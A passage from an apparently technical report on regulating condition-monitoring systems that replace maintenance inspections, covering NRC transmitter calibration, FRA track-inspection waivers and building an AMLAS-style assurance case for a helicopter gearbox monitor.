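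False alerts matter less here than in the gearbox fleet, because an unnecessary flag leads to a calibration that the old schedule required anyway. Even if 10% of the transmitters had drifted, the monitoring would have flagged only about 27% of all transmitters, and technicians could have skipped nearly three quarters of the calibrations.

AMS argued that the remaining misses were acceptable because manual calibration also goes wrong. It put the failure rate at about 1% for monitoring and 5% for manual calibration. AMS sells the method, so these figures deserve some caution, but the comparison is sensible. A regulator does not have to demand perfection from a model that replaces an imperfect inspection. But the operator needs to know how imperfect the inspection is, and few operators measure this.

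NRC also looked at which faults the method could find. Earlier studies had identified 35 ways the transmitters could fail, and monitoring for drift could reveal 31 of them. The other four involve changes in the fluid inside the transmitter or blocked holes that slow its response. Periodic calibration did not check for these either. AMS added a separate analysis of rapid fluctuations in the signal, which can show that a transmitter has become slow.

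#### The decision and the role of machine learning

The NRC completed its final evaluation on 11 August 2021. In September, project manager Holonich (2021) confirmed in *-A Verification of AMS Topical Report AMS-TR-0720R2* that the report was acceptable to the extent set out in that evaluation. Each plant still needs its own licence amendment, and in the draft evaluation NRC staff expected each application to explain how the plant would use the backstops. If a plant cannot carry out the monitoring, the transmitters return to a fixed calibration interval, counted from the last valid assessment.

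AMS reports that Vogtle in Georgia was the first plant to use the method, and that NRC has since approved licence amendments for six reactor units. In April 2026, NRC also accepted an AMS method for monitoring the condition of electrical cables, again with limitations (NRC, 2026).

The transmitter method that AMS described to the NRC did not involve machine learning. Plants must use simple averaging and parity space, and any method based on a model fitted to past data needs separate approval. AMS has since said that the technology at Vogtle includes "machine learning procedures", but a supplier cannot cite the 2021 decision as approval of a learned model for detecting drift.

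The NRC's 2006 review covered neural networks and other methods that predict one sensor's reading from different kinds of sensors. Such a model could detect a drift common to all four pressure sensors, which their average hides, because the readings would no longer fit the temperature and flow. But it would need error-free training data that cover all future operating conditions. The industry got its approval with a method that cannot detect common drift plus a manual calibration that can, a combination that is easier to justify than a network that might detect every drift.

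### Automated inspection of railway track

The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) requires railroads to inspect most main-line track visually twice a week. Railroads also run vehicles that measure the track's geometry, such as the rails' spacing, height and alignment. They may use these vehicles as much as they like without a waiver, but according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*, they need one to reduce visual inspections at the same time.

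#### Seven years of trials without agreement

FRA (2025) gives the history in its latest ruling. In 2018, FRA began approving test programmes at the large freight railroads that combined more geometry measurements with fewer visual inspections. A working group of FRA's safety advisory committee met 11 times to review the results but could not agree on a recommendation. FRA gave BNSF Railway a wider waiver in 2021, refused Norfolk Southern a similar one in 2022 and later ended the other programmes. *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that a federal appeals court ordered FRA to let BNSF expand its programme.

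The trials provided limited evidence despite seven years of work. Each of five programmes used slightly different inspection frequencies, and several railroads never went below the required number of visual inspections. Results from those railroads may show that extra measurements help, but they cannot show that fewer visual inspections are safe. FRA concluded only that the automated measurements had potential safety benefits and that a fuller assessment needed more data.

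#### The request and the ruling

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for a waiver for all its members. FRA received 34 comments. Supporters expected earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more time for high-risk track. Unions and several senators objected that the machines could not see many kinds of defect and that the railroads wanted too long to deal with those they found. On 5 December 2025 FRA granted part of the request:

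| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Average wait before the next one | 1.75 days | 7.6 days | 3.5 days |
| Geometry measurement under the waiver | – | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | – | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a severe one | – | 48 hours | Immediately |

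The average waits hold if inspections are evenly spaced and a defect appears at a random time. These waits matter most for defects such as a washed-out track bed, which the geometry vehicle may not find for weeks.

The time limits start when a qualified person has reviewed the data, not when the vehicle passes over the defect. A railroad with a slow review could therefore meet the 24-hour limit and still run trains over a defect for days. FRA addressed this risk only in general terms, by requiring a prompt review without unreasonable delay.

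The waiver lasts five years, and after the first year FRA will consider whether to allow fewer visual inspections. Railroads must report every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours and submit detailed monthly data, which FRA publishes with its own analysis.

#### A safety limit that depends on the detector

To keep the waiver, a railroad may have no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles measured. A defect counts if trains would have to slow down by at least one speed class until the railroad repairs it. For defects that require a drop of two or more classes, the limit is 0.1 per 100 miles. If either rate exceeds its limit, the railroad has to return to two visual inspections a week until both rates are back within their limits.

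This trigger is clear and quick, and FRA rejected the railroads' request for a two-month grace period. But the limits apply to the condition of the track, not to how well the equipment finds defects. If a stretch of track has 3.6 defects per 100 miles and the vehicle detects only half of them, it reports 1.8 and the railroad passes. If the vehicle detected all of them, the railroad would lose its waiver.

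Staff have to check every reported defect on the track, but these checks cannot reveal defects that the vehicle missed. To guard against missed defects, FRA requires the equipment to meet existing technical requirements, and it may run its own measurement vehicles over the same track and compare the results. It can also suspend the waiver if its inspectors and the railroad's disagree significantly. These independent comparisons are the only direct evidence on sensitivity, so they deserve more attention than the defect rates.

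#### What the first data show

Union Pacific began using the waiver in March 2026, BNSF in April and CSX in July. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the track workers' union, estimates that the waiver covered nearly a third of the large railroads' track miles from July. The union opposes the reduction and says that automated systems can detect only 26% of track defects.

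In the first month on BNSF's southern network, inspectors found 2,560 defects and the automated system found 157. At Union Pacific, the figures were about 610 and 90. The union cites these counts as evidence that people find far more defects, which is true overall, but most of those defects involve ties, fasteners, ballast and other things that a geometry vehicle is not built to measure. The counts therefore strongly support keeping visual inspections, but they are only weak evidence that the vehicle is inaccurate.

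A fairer comparison uses geometry defects alone. In the data that BNSF submitted before it started, inspectors found 156 of these and the automated system found 719. At Union Pacific, inspectors found 16 and the system found 35. Some of the automated counts may include the same defect more than once. The two methods do not simply duplicate each other, since BNSF's inspectors found more of the severe geometry defects, at least 42 against the system's 10, possibly because they walked or drove the track far more often and reached those defects first.

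BMWED also objects that Union Pacific and BNSF submitted only logs and lists of defects, not the underlying measurements. FRA's condition requires "all TGMS [track geometry measurement system] inspection records", a phrase the two sides can read differently. Without the measurements, outsiders cannot check whether a defect an inspector found later was already visible in the data.

Norfolk Southern came under the waiver in August. Four derailments occurred near Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after that date. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the railroad had not reduced its visual inspections there, so the safety record of that track, including these derailments, is not evidence for or against the waiver. FRA made this point in its ruling, and it requires railroads to report how far they have actually reduced their inspections.

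The dispute has also reached Congress. The proposed Secure Tracks Act would put the twice-weekly inspections into law. A House amendment, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada*, would do the same for main-line track above the lowest speed classes. Either measure would take the decision on visual inspections away from FRA.

The ruling does not mention machine learning. The vehicles measure distances and angles, and software compares them with fixed limits in the safety standards. Railroads may submit additional data from camera systems, which could use learned models to recognise broken ties or missing fasteners. FRA did not approve these systems to replace an inspector. They would address many of the defects the union is worried about, but they would need the kind of evidence on missed faults that the current waiver barely requires.

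### Where the regulators agree and differ

The decisions on transmitters and track can be compared with EASA's helicopter guidance:

| | Helicopter vibration (EASA) | Pressure transmitters (NRC) | Track geometry (FRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that the operator can reduce | The inspection named in the approval | Calibration of every transmitter at its normal interval | One of two weekly visual inspections |
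| Main evidence before approval | Fault tests or directly relevant service experience | Years of manual calibrations compared with monitoring | Test programmes with mixed designs |
| Independent check that remains | Depends on the credit | One transmitter per group by the backstop date | Weekly visual inspection |
| Machine learning | Possible if the company demonstrates its performance | Needs separate approval | Not mentioned |

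All three regulators start from the existing inspection and ask what else would find a fault that the monitoring missed. They approve a narrow use and expect the operator to be able to return to the existing inspection. None accepts a general accuracy figure as sufficient. The NRC asked about common drift and unmonitored pressures, and the FRA kept a weekly inspection for defects that the vehicles cannot measure.

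The regulators differ most in how much evidence they require before approval. EASA expects enough to be confident in a system before approving it, then uses service data to confirm that confidence. NRC could draw on decades of comparisons with manual calibration. FRA granted its waiver partly to collect the evidence that the trials had failed to provide. That is much easier to defend when an inspector still checks the track every week than it would be for a gearbox with no other warning of failure.

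The cases also differ in how much outsiders can check. FRA publishes the railroads' monthly reports, so a union can recalculate the results and dispute them. Large parts of the AMS method are redacted from the public documents as commercial secrets. NRC staff could examine more, but other suppliers and independent researchers cannot fully check the limits or the backstops.

### Sector rules or general AI rules?

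Supporters of sector rules can point to both American decisions. The important questions came from engineers who knew how transmitters drift and how track fails, and a general AI checklist would probably not have included them. The dangers also do not depend on whether software has learned from data. A simple average can miss a drift shared by all the transmitters, and the chip detector on LN-OJF, which used no AI, missed a fatal crack. A law that applies only to AI would not cover such systems, and a supplier might choose a cruder method to avoid the paperwork.

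The case for general rules is that sector regulators can overlook problems that are new to them. FRA's conditions do not cover training data, data leakage or retraining. That omission matters little for a vehicle that measures the distance between rails, but it would make the conditions inadequate for a camera system that learns to recognise broken ties. Suppliers also sell similar models to railways, factories and power companies, so it would be wasteful for each regulator to discover separately that random test splits inflate accuracy. Some industries have no specialist regulator with the staff to examine a neural network.

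A general law can require every supplier to document its data, keep logs and control changes to the model, but it cannot settle whether a mechanic may inspect a magnetic plug every 100 hours instead of every 25. "Appropriate" accuracy depends on how fast the bearing fails and what else would detect the failure, so the sector rule has to take precedence for that decision. The EU largely divides the rules this way for aviation, but a factory or a gas network may have to apply the general duties without an equivalent of EASA's guidance on how many fault tests are enough.

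## Building the assurance case

By this stage an operator may have offline scores, fault tests, a silent run, drills and a monitoring plan. A regulator must decide from these whether mechanics may inspect a gearbox less often. An assurance case connects the evidence to that decision. Many industries call it a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

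### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model misses at most 10% of flaking bearings". The evidence might be a record of 22 blind fault tests with 22 detections. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, in this case that a model that missed more than 10% would detect all 22 faults less than one time in ten. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof, such as that bearings flake on the test rig much as they do in flight. If that assumption is false, the test results are still correct but no longer support the claim.

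Engineers build an assurance case by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. Hawkins recommends separating the main argument, which explains how the design controls each hazard, from the reasons for trusting the evidence and from the duties operators must keep performing in service. Cases that mix these together tend to become so long that readers lose track of the main argument.

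### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of an assurance case that covers a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. At the end of each AMLAS stage, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern with its own documents. The whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

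| Stage | Takes in | Produces | Change for a maintenance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component, whatever technology it uses | Include the staff, the review interval and the remaining inspections |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable limits on performance and robustness, with a check that they are the right ones | Count damaged machines and hours of warning, not single readings |
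| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of how the team obtained them | Keep each physical part in one set, and record how someone established its condition |
| 4. Learning | The limits; development and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Compare the model with a simple threshold |
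| 5. Verification | The model, the limits and the verification data | Independent test results and a justification of the test data | Add physical fault tests |
| 6. Deployment | The model; descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the specification of the computers | A log of assumptions, and tests of the installed model | Add the silent run, drills and teardown findings |

In Stages 1 and 2, the team turns a danger into a numerical requirement. In the example, the car must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. The team turns this into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure for object detectors, and has to show that a model with this score meets the requirement. A car acts on the output within seconds, whereas an alert about a gearbox passes through several people over several days, so the scope of a maintenance case has to include those people. Teams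 following the AMLAS guidance should already consider human oversight and automation bias when they set the component's requirements.

Stage 3 needs the most adaptation. AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced between classes. A car maker with too few pictures of heavy rain can add artificial rain, as in the example. Artificial damage is much weaker evidence about a gearbox, and real damage is too rare to balance the classes. But the verification data need not be balanced. Paterson and colleagues expect them to contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, so a test set may consist largely of damaged bearings if the team measures false alerts separately on healthy ones.

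AMLAS also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and lists other kinds of learning as future work. For an anomaly detector trained only on data from healthy machines, the team has to show that those machines were healthy, for instance by taking some apart.

The stages form a loop. When hospitals began to use a prostate-cancer system built with AMLAS, they found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a danger the designers had not listed. Similarly, a gearbox monitor could raise a correct alert but name the wrong bearing, and the team would then have to go back to stage 1.

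### An assurance case for the gearbox monitor

For the imaginary gearbox bearing, the top claim could be: "With plug inspections every 100 hours and vibration monitoring, the fleet of 100 helicopters will miss a dangerous bearing fault no more than once in 20 years." Six smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use: the case covers every fault that the 25-hour inspection guards against | Statement of intended use; list of faults that the plugs reveal | Helicopter manufacturer and operator | A fault that the inspection finds and the list omits |
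| Detectability: flaking changes the vibration at least 45 flight hours before the bearing is unsafe | Fault tests run to the limit of safe operation | Helicopter manufacturer | A flaking bearing with normal vibration, or one that fails sooner |
| Data: the data represent this fleet, and no test bearing was used in training | Log with the serial number, load and origin of every bearing | Model supplier, from operators' records | One bearing in both sets; a bearing type missing from the data |
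| Model performance: the model misses at most 10% of flaking bearings | Blind test of the frozen version | Independent tester | One miss in 22 tests; a different version in service |
| Alert handling: after a correct alert, the helicopter stops flying in time in at least 80% of cases | Drills and response times for real alerts | Operator | Unread downloads; alerts that staff wrongly close |
| Control of changes: the evidence still fits the model, sensors and bearings in use | Version records, regression tests and checks after sensor replacements | Supplier and operator | A change that nobody reported |

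The last column lists defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a form for recording each defeater's source, possible impact, triggering event, response and remaining risk. The operator could add the name of the person who watches for it.

### From a limit on failures to a limit on model error

EASA's objectives cover failures of the monitoring equipment, but not damage that a working model misses. Although engineers normally give failure probabilities only to hardware, Pai treats a missed detection as another kind of failure and adds the model's errors to the fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to a dangerous event. In the taxiing example, the safety assessment allows the warning to fail once in 1,000 flight hours. Missed signs get a share of this allowance, 4 in 10,000 flights. A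 flight passes two signs on average, so the analysis halves this share to 2 in 10,000 per sign. Pai derived the maximum miss rate of 10% per image from that limit.

The gearbox team can work backwards in the same way. Two bearings a year start to flake, so one missed fault in 20 years means that at most 2.5% may get past both the monitoring and the plug inspection. Suppose that flaking leaves metal on the plugs for 60 flight hours before the bearing is unsafe, and that a mechanic notices it nine times out of ten. If L is the permitted share, p the share that the plug inspection misses and h the share of correct alerts that staff handle in time, the model's miss rate may be at most

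m = 1 − (1 − L/p) / h

With inspections every 100 hours, only 60% of flaking bearings are inspected in time, so p is 46%. Staff handle 80% of alerts in time, so 9% of faults (0.20 × 0.46) would get through even with a perfect model. The formula therefore gives a negative number, which means no model is good enough.

With inspections every 50 hours, every flaking bearing gets at least one inspection in time and a fifth of them get two, so p falls to 8.2%. The model is then allowed to miss up to 13%, so the 10% limit in the case is just strict enough. The operator can justify a 50-hour interval for flaking, but would have to improve its alert handling before requesting a 100-hour interval.

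This calculation assumes that the monitoring and the plugs miss faults independently. On LN-OJF, neither the vibration data nor the chip detectors gave a warning. The team should therefore state the assumption in the case and support it with fault tests that record both vibration and metal on the plugs.

A limit also has to be testable. Pai calculates the number of independent test images from

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

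where ε is the permitted error in the measured miss rate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between the required 10% and the 12.4% at which the system would just meet its objective. With δ at 0.001, the test needs about 26,400 images. For the gearbox limits of 10% and 13%, the same formula would require about 17,000 damaged bearings. Pai describes the formula as pessimistic, and the 22 fault tests rely on a less demanding calculation, but no method can distinguish 10% from 13% with a few dozen bearings.

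### A failure mode that nobody tested

The model has been tested only on flaking, but the plugs also catch metal from a damaged bearing cage. The statement of intended use can exclude cage damage, but a longer inspection interval still reduces the protection against it, so the first claim in the table does not hold.

Suppose that the fleet has one damaged cage every five years, that the damage leaves metal on the plugs for 40 flight hours before the bearing seizes, and that the model detects none of it. The expected numbers of missed faults are then:

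| Plug inspection | Missed flaking faults a year | Missed cage faults a year | Average time between missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 25 hours, no monitoring | 0.013 | 0.009 | 45 years |
| Every 35 hours, with monitoring | 0.020 | 0.017 | 27 years |
| Every 50 hours, with monitoring | 0.046 | 0.056 | 10 years |
| Every 100 hours, with monitoring | 0.26 | 0.13 | Under 3 years |

At 50 hours, the rare cage faults now cause more misses than flaking, and the fleet exceeds its limit of one missed fault in 20 years. The operator can reduce the credit to 35 hours, which meets the limit without new tests of the model.

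Alternatively, mechanics could check the plugs every 50 hours and the oil filter halfway between plug checks. If the filter reveals both kinds of damage as reliably as the plugs do, the fleet would miss one fault about every 78 years. This is worthwhile only if the filter check takes less work than the plug inspection it replaces.

The 35-hour interval meets the limit but is less safe than the old programme, which missed one fault in 45 years. Its acceptability depends on how the top claim defines "safe". Hawkins and colleagues say that a team can base its criterion on an existing system, standards, or the views of experts and users. If the operator had promised to be at least as safe as before, the 35-hour interval would fail and the filter check would pass.

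### The Nimrod and the search for supporting evidence

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. The main criticism of assurance cases is that this encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it.

The classic example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case, according to the summary in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than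 £400,000, according to an extract in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A maintenance team could easily assume the same about a gearbox that has never failed.

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is independent review, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. She prefers detailed rules based on past accidents. Such rules work well for familiar equipment, but machine-learned maintenance models have few past accidents to base them on. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult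 or even impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

### Looking for evidence against the claim

Hawkins accepts the criticism and proposes that authors challenge their own case each time they break down a claim, before any outside review. In an example about an insulin pump, the developers list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as dangers. When they look for evidence against their list, they find that earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, so they have to extend the case.

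A team can respond to a challenge in five ways. Suppose someone objects that bearings from a new supplier might crack beneath the surface. The team could show that the objection is wrong, change the design or the argument, or give better reasons for trusting the existing evidence. It could also add a duty for the operator, such as rejecting bearings from that supplier, or monitor for the problem by cutting open used bearings. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of challenges even after the team has answered them, so that reviewers can see what the team considered.

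*Assurance 2.0* (2020) goes further with the countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the gearbox, a second team would try to prove that 50-hour inspections are unsafe. It would look for faults that shed little metal, damaged bearings with normal vibration, and alerts that staff closed too early. Such a team would probably have noticed the cage faults, because it would start from what the old inspection caught.

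It is uncertain how well these methods work. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. All of them used review, and 63% used defeaters. Some worried about relying too heavily on review by colleagues, and many distrusted methods that calculate a single number for confidence. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so defeaters may be less common elsewhere. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial cases that mentioned no defeaters.

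The most direct evidence comes from an assurance case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Four experienced authors built the case by looking systematically for doubts, and found some that the system's documents did not detail. The work cost very little compared with the system. But three of the four worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases, and finding more doubts does not necessarily prevent accidents.

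Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, though they add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence. Their concession carries weight because Habli and Hawkins also helped to develop AMLAS. Leveson has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson challenges this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Offshore oil work is dangerous under any regulatory system, so simply comparing industries cannot show whether safety cases work.

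A regulator should treat a well-organised assurance case as a convenient way to find weaknesses, not as additional evidence of safety. The gearbox case was useful because it showed that the model could pass its test even though the longer inspection interval was unsafe.

### What the supplier has to disclose

The operator can't write this case alone, because much of the evidence belongs to the model supplier. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, list the minimum evidence for a learned component in an aircraft. It covers the requirements, the data, the design and performance of the model, its conversion into working software, and the checks on each of these. They do not say how much evidence is enough. For a maintenance model, an operator needs at least:

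- the exact version, its inputs and alert limit, and the operating conditions for which the supplier designed it
- an identifier for every physical part in the training and test data, with the source of each label
- the number of damaged parts behind each result, separately for each failure mode and load range
- every known miss and failed test, including those from earlier versions that led to a change
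- results from the software that will run in service, as well as from the original model
- the supplier's assumptions about sensors, mountings, computers and the time staff take to respond
- faults that the model missed at other customers, and notice of any change before it takes effect

Suppliers have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential. Training data may belong to other customers, and a competitor could use the model's parameters to copy it. The operator rarely needs the parameters, but it needs to know that no bearing's data was used in both training and testing. An independent assessor can check this under a confidentiality agreement and report the result.

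If the supplier refuses even that, the operator can test the model on damaged bearings that the supplier has never had. This would be the best evidence in any case, but few operators have 22 such bearings. Without them, the claim about model performance is unsupported, so the operator should use the model only as an extra warning and keep the plug inspection at 25 hours.
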